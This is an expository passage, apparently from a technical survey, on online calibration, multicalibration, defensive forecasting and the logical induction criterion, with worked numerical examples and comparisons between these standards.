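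The tests also let a user estimate a policy's gain before trying it. If a predictor f passes the multiaccuracy test with tolerance ε for the patients a policy treats, then the average of f(x) − θ over all patients, counting untreated patients as 0, is within ε of the policy's true gain at every treatment cost θ. Having the lowest loss in a class does not by itself guarantee such an estimate. For the linear fit, the estimate is exact when the policy treats patients with a = 1 and 0.025 too low when it treats only those with both symptoms.

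## Predicting outcomes one at a time, whatever produces them

The guarantees so far assume that all cases come from one fixed distribution, but this assumption often fails. Early in a pandemic, a hospital must predict how ill each new patient will become while the disease is reaching new groups of people and doctors are still learning to treat it. *Online Multivalid Learning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to motivate guarantees that don't assume any distribution.

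This online setting has T rounds. In round t the forecaster sees an input xₜ, announces a probability pₜ and then learns the outcome yₜ. An adversary who knows the forecaster's method may choose the inputs and outcomes. The violation of a test c is now the absolute value of the average of c(xₜ, pₜ)(yₜ − pₜ) over the rounds played, so it measures performance only on those rounds, not on new cases.

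### Calibration on every sequence

Dawid proposed in 1982 that forecasts should at least be calibrated. For each forecast value v, the expected number of events is v times the number of rounds with that forecast. The calibration error of a sequence is usually defined as the sum, over all v, of the absolute difference between the actual and expected numbers. If it rains on 36 of the 100 days with a forecast of 0.3, those days add 6 to the error. The forecaster succeeds if the error grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, because the error per round then tends to zero.

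Some sequences seem to make this impossible. Suppose the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast below 0.5 is then too low by more than 0.5, and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. Errors at any one forecast value all have the same sign, so they cannot cancel, and the calibration error after T forecasts is at least T/2, whatever the forecaster does.

Randomising helps if the outcome cannot depend on the forecaster's random draw. Under the standard rules, as stated by Dai and Fishelson (2026) in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, the forecaster and the adversary choose simultaneously. The adversary may know how likely each forecast is, but not which one the forecaster will draw. The contrary rule can then depend only on the average forecast, and the event happens exactly when that average is below one half.

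Suppose the forecaster draws 0.49 with probability 0.51 and 0.51 with probability 0.49 on odd rounds, and swaps these probabilities on even rounds. The average forecast is 0.4998 on odd rounds and 0.5002 on even ones, so the event happens on every odd round and on no even round. In the long run, 51% of the 0.49 forecasts fall on odd rounds, so the event happens after 51% of them. It happens after 49% of the 0.51 forecasts. Both frequencies differ from the forecast by 0.02, and the difference is smaller if the two forecast values are closer to one half.

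This forecaster knows the adversary's rule, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. Their randomised method has an expected calibration error of at most order T^(2/3) on every sequence. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showed in 2003 that a forecaster can also be calibrated on countably many sets of days at once, such as the even days, the prime-numbered days or the days that follow 40 days of rain. Dwork and colleagues call this the "moral equivalent" of multicalibration for infinite sequences.

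Another solution is to use tests that cannot separate 0.49 from 0.51. If the event again depends on the announced number, the forecaster can toss a fair coin between these two values. The error y − p is then 0.51 after a forecast of 0.49 and −0.51 after a forecast of 0.51. These errors cancel if a test gives both values the same weight, and if the weights differ by at most 0.02, the violation is at most about 0.005. Smooth calibration requires a predictor to pass only tests of this kind, whose weight changes by no more than the forecast does. Alternating between 0.49 and 0.51 would also work here.

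### Any test that the truth passes

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, generalizes from calibration to any test that reads a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and either passes or rejects the forecasts. He assumes only that a forecaster who announces the process's own conditional probabilities passes, whatever the process is. He proves that, for any such test, a forecaster can produce forecasts that pass on every sequence of outcomes.

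The proof treats forecasting as a game against Nature, who picks the sequence, perhaps at random. Suppose the true probabilities pass the test with probability at least 0.99, whatever procedure Nature uses. A forecaster who knew that procedure could then announce its conditional probabilities and pass with at least that probability. By the minimax theorem, a player in such a game who commits to a random strategy first can guarantee as much as one who sees the opponent's random strategy before choosing. So there is a randomised forecasting strategy that passes with probability at least 0.99 on every sequence. The proof doesn't give a practical way to compute it.

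### Defensive forecasting

In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced defensive forecasting, a direct method. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes it as correcting past mistakes instead of trying to foresee the future. It works for tests whose weights are continuous in the forecast.

Take k tests c₁, …, cₖ. For each test, let Rⱼ be the running total of cⱼ(xₛ, pₛ)(yₛ − pₛ) over the past rounds. In the current round, define

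S(p) = R₁c₁(xₜ, p) + … + Rₖcₖ(xₜ, p).

This is a combined test that gives more weight to the tests that have exposed larger errors. One can picture a tester who buys S(p) bets on the event at the price p and gains S(p)(y − p). The forecaster looks for a price at which the tester cannot gain, whether y is 0 or 1:

- If S(1) ≥ 0, forecast 1. The tester is buying, and y − 1 is never positive.
- If S(0) ≤ 0, forecast 0. The tester is selling, and y − 0 is never negative.
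- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere between them. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast it.

Suppose there are two tests, with weights 1 and p. The forecaster has said 0.2 on 50 days, 21 of them rainy, and 0.8 on another 50, 31 of them rainy. There were 11 more rainy days than expected in the first group and 9 fewer in the second. Then R₁ = 11 − 9 = 2 and R₂ = 0.2 × 11 − 0.8 × 9 = −5, so S(p) = 2 − 5p, and the next forecast is 0.4, where S(p) = 0.

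The errors stay small because the sum of squares R₁² + … + Rₖ² grows by at most k per round. Each round changes it by 2(y − p)S(p) plus (y − p)² times the sum of the squared weights. The forecaster has made the first term zero or negative, and the second is at most k. After T rounds the sum of squares is therefore at most kT, so no test has a violation above √(k/T). With two tests and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 0.014. In a logical inductor, traders who bet on logical sentences play a role similar to the tester's.

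The argument covers both outcomes, so it holds even if the adversary sees the forecast before choosing the outcome. If a test's weight jumps, S may change sign without passing through zero. In a related problem, Perdomo and Recht handle jumps with a method due to Foster. The forecaster randomly picks one of two values, one on each side of the jump, with probabilities that make the average of S zero. The tester's expected gain is then proportional to the distance between the two values, which the forecaster can make arbitrarily small. This requires the adversary to choose the outcome without seeing which value the forecaster picked.

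Defensive forecasting can also handle infinitely many tests at once, if a formula gives the inner products of their weights. Vovk used this to get smooth calibration with a total error of at most √(2T), without any randomness. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) identifies defensive forecasting with the tester using follow the regularised leader, a standard online learning method that favours whatever has done best so far but penalises extreme choices.

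### How fast the errors shrink

Ordinary calibration is harder than smooth calibration because its tests can treat 0.49 and 0.51 in opposite ways. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), by Collina and co-authors, explains the rate T^(2/3). By the minimax argument, we can assume that the forecaster knows the probability of each outcome. Rounding it to a multiple of 1/m adds at most T/m to the total error. Each of the m values then occurs about T/m times, so its count of events differs from the expected count by about √(T/m) by chance, which adds up to about √(mT) over all m values. The two errors are equal, at about T^(2/3), when m = T^(1/3). In a million rounds, m is 100 and each error is about 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

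A forecaster can do better than honest rounding by choosing forecasts whose errors cancel earlier ones. For example, if too many events have followed forecasts of 0.6 and today's probability is 0.58, forecasting 0.6 offsets some of the excess. Dagan and colleagues (2025) used such cancellation to bring the exponent below 2/3 for the first time, but did not specify by how much. Dai and Fishelson give the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.6629, which reduces the error over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, ignoring constants. Both proofs use the minimax step and so do not yield an efficient algorithm, but Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, constructs an efficient forecaster with some exponent below 2/3. The best known lower bound is T^0.54389, or about 1,800 for a million rounds, so the optimal rate is still unknown.

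Gupta and colleagues turned the minimax argument into a multicalibration algorithm whose running time per round is proportional to the number of groups. Its largest error in any single cell of a group, as a share of all rounds, is about √(log N/T) for N groups and T rounds, or roughly 0.003 for 1,000 groups and a million rounds. When the errors are instead added up over the forecast values, later algorithms reach T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. Collina and co-authors prove that no algorithm can do better, so multicalibration is strictly harder than calibration.

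In the proof, the input xₜ is itself the probability of the event, so the forecaster could simply forecast xₜ. The input cycles through about T^(1/3) evenly spaced values between 1/4 and 3/4. The three groups are the rounds in which the forecast is well above xₜ, well below it, or close to it. If the forecaster moves her forecasts well away from xₜ to cancel old errors, those rounds fall in the "above" or "below" group, where the errors have the same sign on average and add up. If she stays close to xₜ, she must use different forecasts for different inputs, and the chance errors in the "close" group add up to about T^(2/3).

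Membership in these groups depends on the forecast. With a fixed number of groups that depend only on the input, the forecaster can run a separate copy of a calibrated method for each combination of memberships (up to 1,024 copies for ten groups) and achieve the same rate as for calibration alone. But with about (log T)³ such groups, the T^(2/3) lower bound holds again, up to logarithmic factors.

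| Requirement | Total error that a forecaster can guarantee | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | T^0.6629 | T^0.5439 |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of groups that depend on the input | same rate as calibration | same as calibration |
| Multicalibration, about (log T)³ groups that depend on the input | T^(2/3), up to logarithms | T^(2/3), up to logarithms |
| Multicalibration, three groups that depend on the forecast | T^(2/3), up to logarithms | T^(2/3) |
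| A family of tests suited to defensive forecasting | √T | √T |

A total error of T^(2/3) is an average error of T^(−1/3), so reaching an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* points out that the exponent is the same when examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Multicalibration against an adversary therefore requires little extra data, at least in the worst case.

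### Text, rainfall and other rich outcomes

Each distinguisher still corresponds to a test on the errors y − p, so Perdomo and Recht can use defensive forecasting to obtain an online form of outcome indistinguishability, even when the real outcomes are not random.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Defensive Generation*, extend this to outcomes with many possible values. In each round the forecaster announces a distribution and then sees the real outcome. After T rounds, their algorithm keeps the difference between each distinguisher's total over the real outcomes and its expected total over outcomes drawn from the announced distributions on the order of √T, even for infinite families of distinguishers. If the real outcomes were drawn from those distributions, chance would produce differences of the same size. The algorithm needs about 1/ε² rounds to reach an average error of ε. If one instead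 adds up the calibration error over every forecast distribution, the number of rounds needed can grow like the number of possible outcomes raised to a power of 1/ε.

One application is predicting text, where the forecaster gives a distribution over the next token (a word or part of a word). The tests are linear functions of a vector that summarizes the preceding text, and a trained language model could supply this vector. If the vectors and the tests have length at most 1, the average violation after a million tokens is at most 0.004, whatever the size of the vocabulary. These tests don't depend on the announced distribution, so they correspond to multiaccuracy, not multicalibration.

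Another application is forecasting daily rainfall in all 50 US states. The tests check the average in each state and the products for pairs of states, so that when a storm is forecast in Massachusetts, the forecast probability of rain in Rhode Island also rises. The algorithm passes these tests with distributions that contain only 51 possible rainfall patterns each day. A test that checked whether the actual rainfall matched one of those patterns would immediately distinguish real outcomes from simulated ones, but the family of tests does not include it.

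### Passing without knowing anything

A forecaster can pass all these tests without knowing anything about the process. Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example in which the average forecast only has to match the frequency of rain. If a forecaster announces yesterday's outcome each day, as a probability of 0 or 1, the average forecast over T days is off by at most 1/T. Tests of upper limits can be even easier to pass. A forecaster who must name a rainfall limit that holds on 90% of days can name an enormous amount on nine days out of ten and a negative amount on the tenth, without ever looking at the weather.

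Results by Lehrer in 2001, by Olszewski and Sandroni in 2008 and 2009, and by others show that the problem is general. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts* sums up this literature as showing that "empirical tests cannot distinguish between these two types of experts", meaning those who know the process and those who forecast strategically. Shmaya proved that an ignorant expert can manipulate any Borel test on infinite sequences. Borel tests are built in countably many steps from conditions on finitely many rounds, and they include practically any test one could write down.

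A test of a forecaster differs from a distinguisher in OI. A forecaster aims to pass a test, and Sandroni's theorem applies only to tests that the truth passes. Sandroni's forecaster therefore only has to pass as often as the truth does under the process where the truth is least likely to pass. Neither answer from a distinguisher counts as success, and the predictor must match its acceptance rate on the real outcomes. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that compares the frequency of an event in two groups and rejects with probability equal to the difference. If the real frequencies are 0.9 and 0.1, it accepts 20% of the time, so a predictor that made it accept 90% of the time would fail. This distinguisher would be useless as a test in Sandroni's sense because it would usually reject the truth. Online OI is still achievable without knowing the process that produces the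 outcomes, because the truth passes the corresponding tests on the prediction errors, up to chance.

The objection is weaker when the predictor must be fixed before the test data arrive. Someone who commits in advance to a number for every patient's file can't offset earlier errors with later predictions, as an online forecaster can. To pass the tests on new patients, she must have learned the frequencies in the groups that the tests examine.

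One reply is to compare forecasters with each other. Suppose the chance of rain alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, one forecaster knows this, and the other always says 0.5. After 50 days, with probability about 0.99, the informed forecaster has assigned the observed weather more than 1,000 times the probability the other assigned it. If a forecaster announces the true probabilities, the chance that a rival ever assigns the observed outcomes 100 times as much probability is at most 1 in 100. This comparison only ranks the forecasters present, who may all be ignorant, and it requires them to announce at the same time. Perdomo and Recht describe a defensive forecaster who sees the forecasts of N experts first and whose average cross-entropy loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best expert by at most log(N)/T. With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is less than 0.0005.

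A test can also detect ignorance if the forecaster's computing power is limited. One such test applies only when the outcomes spell out, in binary, a large product of two primes followed by its smaller prime factor. The forecaster fails if her forecasts gave the factor's digits, taken together, a probability below 1/1,000. Someone who announces the true probabilities fails with probability at most 1/1,000, because only one string of digits can make her fail, and only if it was that unlikely. An ignorant forecaster who passes on every sequence must usually give the correct factor a probability of at least 1/1,000 before seeing it. She could then factor the number by drawing outcomes from her own forecasts a few thousand times, and no known method does this efficiently on an ordinary computer. Fortnow and Vohra developed this idea in 2009. But such a test detects only ignorance of facts that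 are hard to compute, and a forecaster with modest computing power can still pass the usual calibration tests.

A constant forecast can be calibrated and still uninformative, so we can also require low loss. Perdomo and Recht supplement the tests for smooth calibration with tests based on the inputs and the forecast. The resulting forecasts are smoothly calibrated, and their total squared loss exceeds that of the best linear function of the inputs, with weights of limited size, by at most an amount of order √T. If it rains every second day and the inputs record whether the day is odd or even, the average loss must fall towards 0, so the forecaster learns the pattern without having known it in advance. If no linear function of the inputs predicts the rain, her average loss may stay near 0.25, the loss from always forecasting 0.5. Perdomo and Recht stress that no algorithm can guarantee that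 the best linear function will fit the data well, or that the future will resemble the past.

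## How the logical induction criterion compares

The outcomes so far have been events that someone eventually observes, such as rain or illness. A predictor with limited computing power can also be unsure of facts that follow from information it already has. The 87,653rd digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, but most people could only give a probability that it is a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so anyone certain of the sum must also be certain of the digit.

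A classic argument for the laws of probability is that people who break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. A bookmaker who has computed the answer to a mathematical question can make such a book against anyone who hasn't, so only a reasoner with unlimited computing power could avoid every Dutch book. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires only that no bettor whose strategy an efficient program can produce makes unlimited gains while risking limited losses.

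### The criterion

On each day n = 1, 2, 3, ..., a market uses a program to give every sentence of a formal language a price between 0 and 1. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so its price can serve as a probability. Traders may buy or sell any number of shares, including fractions, at the day's price.

A deductive process is a program that outputs a growing list of sentences. For example, the list on day n could hold every sentence with a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers. A world assigns true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes every listed sentence true and respects the meaning of "and", "or" and "not". A plausible world may still contain a contradiction that the process has not yet exposed.

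A trading strategy for day n is a formula that turns the prices up to and including day n into a number of shares to buy in each of finitely many sentences, with negative numbers for sales. The formula must be continuous, so a small change in prices can cause only a small change in the trade. For example, one strategy buys shares in a sentence φ and sells the same number in its double negation, where that number is the price of "not not φ" minus the price of φ. If φ costs 0.4 and "not not φ" costs 0.5, the strategy buys 0.1 shares of φ for 0.04 and sells 0.1 shares of "not not φ" for 0.05. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, which leaves a gain of 0.01.

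A trader is a sequence of strategies, one for each day, and is efficiently computable if a program can output the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. Its net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

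Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most 10 by then and gains 0.5 on each share bought afterward. A trader can also gain from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. Ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3 cost 5 in total, and once "φ or ψ" has been proved, they are worth at least 10 in every plausible world.

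The lower limit excludes gains that come from luck. A trader who pays 0.5 a day for shares that are true half the time, with no pattern, will be up or down by roughly √n/2 after n days. Her gains and losses both grow without limit over time, so she does not exploit the market.

### Buying digits of pi at 0.05

Let φₙ be the sentence that the digit of pi at position Ack(n, n) is a 7. The Ackermann function Ack grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too large to write out in full. Each φₙ is short and either true or false, but the deductive process needs far longer than n days to settle it. Suppose that one in ten of these digits is a 7 and that no efficient program can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. The market prices φₙ at 0.05 on day n.

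A trader who buys one share every day does not exploit the market, because her possible losses have no limit. She does profit on the shares that settle. After 1,000 have settled, she has spent 50 on them and received about 100. But unsettled shares pile up much faster than the process settles them, and in the worst plausible world they are all worthless. Her net worth in that world is close to −50 after 1,000 days, and it keeps falling by about 0.05 a day.

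A trader can avoid the problem by holding at most one unsettled share at a time, waiting for each answer before she buys the next share. The wait may be extremely long, but the criterion does not penalize waiting. Each settled share gains 0.05 on average, so her total is bounded below and grows without limit.

The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues also makes the trader's strategy continuous and efficient. For continuity, she could buy a full share at 0.06 or below, half a share at 0.07 and none at 0.08 or above. For efficiency, on day n she checks whether each earlier digit has settled but runs each check for only n steps, so she may learn an answer late but will not learn a wrong one.

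A market that offers φₙ at 0.05 infinitely often is therefore not a logical inductor, and a similar trader who sells rules out prices that stay above 0.10, so the price of φₙ on day n must approach 0.10. This result depends on the unproved assumption that these digits look random to efficient programs. If every φₙ were a theorem, the same argument with a frequency of 1 would show that the price approaches 1, even if the proofs take far longer than n days to find.

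### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm starts by setting prices against a single trader whose formula for the day is known. It considers an adjustment that raises the price of each sentence by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, with any result above 1 set to 1 and any result below 0 set to 0. Because the formula is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only at 1 and sells only at 0, so it cannot gain in any world.

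For a single sentence, defensive forecasting finds such a price by halving an interval. When there are many sentences, and trades in one may depend on the prices of others, the algorithm searches through all finite lists of rational prices until it finds one that limits the trader's possible gain on day n to at most 2⁻ⁿ, so her total gain over all days is less than 1.

The algorithm then combines all efficient traders into one. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and trader k joins on day k. Because one trader's losses could offset another's gains, the algorithm uses versions of each trader with limited losses. For every whole number b, it makes a version with budget b and scales down any trade that could take that version's net worth below −b. The version of trader k with budget b gets weight 2^(−(k + b)), so the combined trader can lose at most 2.

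Suppose the tenth trader never loses as much as 3 from the day it joins. A budget of 3 then never restricts its trades, and its weight is 2⁻¹³, or 1/8,192. The combined trader gains at most 1 and the other versions together lose at most 2, so the tenth trader can never gain more than 3 × 8,192 = 24,576. Every trader with limited losses has such a ceiling, so none of them can exploit the market. For a given budget, the ceiling doubles with each step down the list.

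Setting prices this way takes a great deal of computation. If the day's trades involve 50 sentences, the algorithm must check each candidate list of prices against up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time unspecified because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. They do not intend the algorithm for practical use, and compare it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction from data. The polynomial time limit for traders is not essential, as *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes. A stricter limit would give a less capable inductor that could run faster.

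No program can calculate how long a logical inductor takes to recognise each theorem. Suppose one could calculate, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. To test whether a sentence is provable, one could then search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price that is outside some margin after the day calculated for it. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its price has a limit below 1, so the search finds such a price. This procedure would decide provability in arithmetic, which no program can do.

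### Multicalibration as a bet

The tests in multicalibration are also bets. Suppose a bettor buys c(x, f(x)) shares in the event y = 1, where a negative number means a sale. Each share costs f(x) and pays y, so she gains c(x, f(x))(y − f(x)). The violation is the absolute value of her expected gain. A predictor therefore passes the test with tolerance ε exactly when neither she nor someone who makes the opposite trades earns more than ε per case on average. It is multicalibrated when this holds for every bettor in the class.

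In the two-bit example, a bettor who buys one share when the linear fit predicts 0.1 or 0.9 and sells one when it predicts 0.5 gains 0.1 on average at each price. A bettor who buys whenever a = 1 loses 0.1 per share on the patients priced at 0.5 and gains 0.1 on those priced at 0.9, so she breaks even. The first strategy corresponds to the calibration test that the linear fit fails, and the second to the multiaccuracy test that it passes.

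A trader's gain on a sentence has the same form, the number of shares times the difference between the truth value and the price. Both algorithms move prices in the direction of the trade, multicalibration by replacing f with f + βc and logical induction by adjusting the price of each sentence. The multicalibration algorithm repeats its updates until no bettor has an edge above ε, while the logical induction algorithm solves each day for prices at which the combined trader has almost no edge.

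Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration with a tolerance of 0.01 allow a bettor to earn up to 10,000 over a million cases. Defensive forecasting allows less, but its limit on a tester's total gain still grows like √T over T rounds. A logical inductor sets a fixed limit on the total gain of each trader with bounded losses, however long trading continues.

### Where the standards differ

In multicalibration, each bet settles once, when the forecast is compared with its outcome, whether the cases come from a fixed distribution or an adversary. A logical inductor reprices every sentence each day, and the deductive process may settle a sentence late or never. Traders can sell their shares in the meantime, which forces every price to converge. If a price fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share low and sell it high, gaining more than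 0.2 each time with only one share at risk. Multicalibration doesn't require forecasts to converge, because it never compares two forecasts for the same case.

Multicalibration has finite guarantees, such as the bound of 1/(4ε²) updates and the sample size of about 1/ε³, but the logical induction criterion concerns only behavior in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor, so no finite record of prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. For example, a program could price every sentence at 0 for the first billion days and still meet it.

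The designer of a multicalibrated predictor chooses the class of tests, while the logical induction criterion allows every trader that a polynomial-time program can generate. This changes the result in the hidden-rule example, where a small table of probabilities was enough against every efficient distinguisher that lacked the key. Suppose the key has 256 bits and the deductive process announces patient n's outcome after the market has priced it. One efficient trader has the key built in and can compute each outcome in advance, so a logical inductor must eventually price the outcomes near 0 or 1.

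The algorithm has no shortcut for finding this key. It works through its list of programs, and the trader joins on the day that matches its place on the list, which for most keys is later than day 10⁷⁶. Multicalibration keeps the search feasible by limiting the class of tests. Logical induction avoids that limit, but the delay can be enormous.

Traders also enforce logical relations between sentences, which separate tests on each sentence do not. Suppose a sentence is true 70% of the time when a = 1 and 30% of the time when a = 0, and the two values of a are equally common. A predictor gives the sentence 0.7 or 0.3 accordingly, but always gives its negation 0.5. Both sets of predictions are calibrated. When a = 0, the two prices add up to 0.8, so a trader can buy both shares for 0.8 and is sure to receive 1. When a = 1, they add up to 1.2, and she can sell both for a sure profit of 0.2. She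 doesn't need to know the value of a or what the sentence means.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficient program can write down linear inequalities that hold between truth values, the prices on day n satisfy that day's inequalities in the limit, even if the truth values take far longer to compute. For example, if a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the day-n prices of its three possible outputs on input n must approach a sum of 1, even if no single proof covers all inputs. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the group's seven prices must approach a sum of 3, whether or not the prices distinguish the true sentences from the false ones.

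A multicalibration test can pick out the cases that receive a prediction of exactly 0.3, but a trader's purchases must change continuously with the price, like the weights in smooth calibration. The change can get steeper over time, for example going from a full share to none over a price range of 1/n on day n, but a small enough change in price on any given day has almost no effect on the trade. The algorithm needs this continuity because each day's prices and trades depend on each other. Exact tests cause no such difficulty under a fixed distribution, where the prediction doesn't influence the outcome.

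The standards also differ on questions that are never settled. Multicalibration averages only over cases with outcomes, while a trader's net worth includes gains in any plausible world, even if the deductive process never confirms them. Suppose the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, and its price falls towards 0. A trader can buy a share when the price drops below 1/2, another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. She spends less than 1 in total, but her gains grow without limit in worlds where the sentence is true, and some such world always remains plausible. The logical induction criterion rules this out, so a logical inductor's price for the sentence must have a limit above 0 and, by the same argument for its negation, below 1.

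If a program runs forever but the axioms cannot prove it, a logical inductor's price of "this program halts" stays above 0 in the limit. But for any computable function g, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "this program halts within g(n) steps" approaches 0.

### Calibration in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues derive several forms of calibration from the criterion. One applies to any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can list and the axioms either prove or disprove. If the nth sentence's price on day n is between a and b for infinitely many n, and the frequency of truth among those sentences converges, it converges to a number between a and b. Sentences priced near a or b count only partly toward this frequency.

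The condition that the frequency converges is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether a far-out digit of pi is even. A reasoner who cannot compute these digits should assign each sentence a probability of 0.5. But each new cluster makes up about 90% of all the sentences so far, so the frequency of true sentences is at least 90% after a true cluster and at most about 10% after a false one. It swings between these extremes forever and never settles at 0.5.

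In this case the theorem guarantees only that the frequency keeps returning arbitrarily close to the range from a to b. An online forecaster would do better, because it learns each outcome before the next round and would see early in a cluster how that cluster had turned out. The logical inductor must assign probabilities to the whole cluster before the digit is available.

A reasoner can repair its calibration by making deliberately wrong forecasts, so Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a stronger property, close to multicalibration. The sentence for each day i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 that an efficient program can compute as a continuous function of the prices so far. If the weights sum to infinity, the weighted average of price minus truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0.

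The weights correspond to the test c(x, f(x)), with the sentence as the input and its price as the prediction. Multicalibration bounds every weighted average error by a stated tolerance, whereas this theorem guarantees only that the average comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often. The average is guaranteed to converge to 0 if the weights select sentences so sparsely that an efficient program can work out each answer before the next selected sentence must be priced. This brings the setting closer to online forecasting, but there is still no guaranteed rate of convergence.

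### A sentence that refers to its own price

A program computes the market's prices, so if the axioms can describe computer programs, the language contains sentences about those prices. Gödel's diagonal lemma then gives, for each day n, a sentence χₙ that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. This is the logical version of an adversary who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

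The sentence is true if its price is below 0.5 and false otherwise, so a buyer at 0.4 gains 0.6 per share, as does a seller at 0.6. A trader who could buy a share at every price below 0.5 and sell one at every price from 0.5 upwards would gain at least 0.5 a day. If the criterion allowed such traders, no market could meet it. A continuous strategy must pass through zero between buying and selling. For example, a trader who buys a share at 0.49 or below, sells one at 0.51 or above, and varies her trade linearly in between makes no trade at 0.5.

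Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 0.5, or p if the threshold is p instead. The sentence is true if the price falls slightly below the threshold and false otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, a share costs about 0.8, so buyers would profit if these sentences were reliably true more than 80% of the time, and sellers would profit if they were reliably true less often. If the frequency of truth converges, the price must be just below the threshold on 80% of days and just above it on the other 20%, with no pattern that an efficient trader can use. After day n, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and determine whether the sentence is true.

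Randomised forecasters can handle an adversary that tries to contradict their forecasts because the adversary doesn't know which of two nearby values they will draw. Logical induction uses deterministic prices and relies instead on the traders' limited precision.

Prices of sentences about other prices also generally become accurate. Suppose the market prices φₙ at 0.65 on every day n. The day-n price of "φₙ has a price between 0.6 and 0.7 on day n" must then approach 1. If the market always prices φₙ at 0.75 instead, the price of that sentence must approach 0. The theorem does not cover prices of φₙ within a small margin of 0.6 or 0.7, and this margin can shrink to zero over time.

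The relation between current and later prices is blurred in a similar way. Roughly, conditional on the market later pricing a sentence above 0.95, its present price must be at least about 0.95. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price on a later day is below 0.5. Its present probability is near 0 conditional on that later price being exactly 0.5, because the sentence would then be false, but about 0.5 conditional on the later price being extremely close to 0.5.

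### Related criteria for bounded reasoners

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer proposed a criterion for decisions in 2023 called bounded inductive rationality. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates its reward and then receives the reward. In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward. The criterion also involves efficiently computable hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

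Suppose the agent can take 0.08 for certain or a ticket that pays 1 if a far-out digit of pi is a 7, and it learns the result after each ticket. One hypothesis always recommends the ticket and estimates its reward at 0.09. Tickets pay 0.10 on average, so the tests cannot reject this hypothesis, and the agent's estimate can be below 0.09 only finitely many times. Because its estimates cannot exceed its rewards on average, the agent must take the ticket most of the time. This criterion needs only the rewards of the options the agent chose, while a logical inductor must price every sentence in the language.

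Kosoy (2017) studies how to forecast sequences of observations using incomplete models, which are convex sets of probability distributions over infinite sequences. An incomplete model can describe some features of the data and leave the rest open. For example, one such model contains every distribution in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, with no restriction on the odd-numbered bits. Kosoy constructs a forecaster for any countable list of these models. If the true process belongs to one of them, the forecasts converge to that model, under a distance that gives little weight to the far future. The list need not contain the true process itself, so the forecaster can learn that even-numbered bits repeat the previous bit even if nothing on its list describes the odd-numbered ones.

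Kosoy and Appel's optimal polynomial-time estimators, from 2016, are the closest of these proposals to multicalibration. They estimate a function with values between 0 and 1 on inputs drawn from a sequence of distributions, one for each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A polynomial-time estimator is optimal if its expected squared error exceeds that of any other polynomial-time estimator by at most an amount that shrinks towards zero at a specified rate as k grows.

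An optimal estimator also passes every polynomial-time test c(x, P(x)), up to a vanishing tolerance. If it failed one by β, the usual update would lower its squared error by at least β² and still run in polynomial time. An estimator whose error is within 0.0001 of the best therefore has no violation above 0.01. Conversely, suppose P passes all these tests, and let L be the expected squared error. Then

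L(P) − L(Q) = 2E[(Q(x) − P(x))(g(x) − P(x))] − E[(Q(x) − P(x))²].

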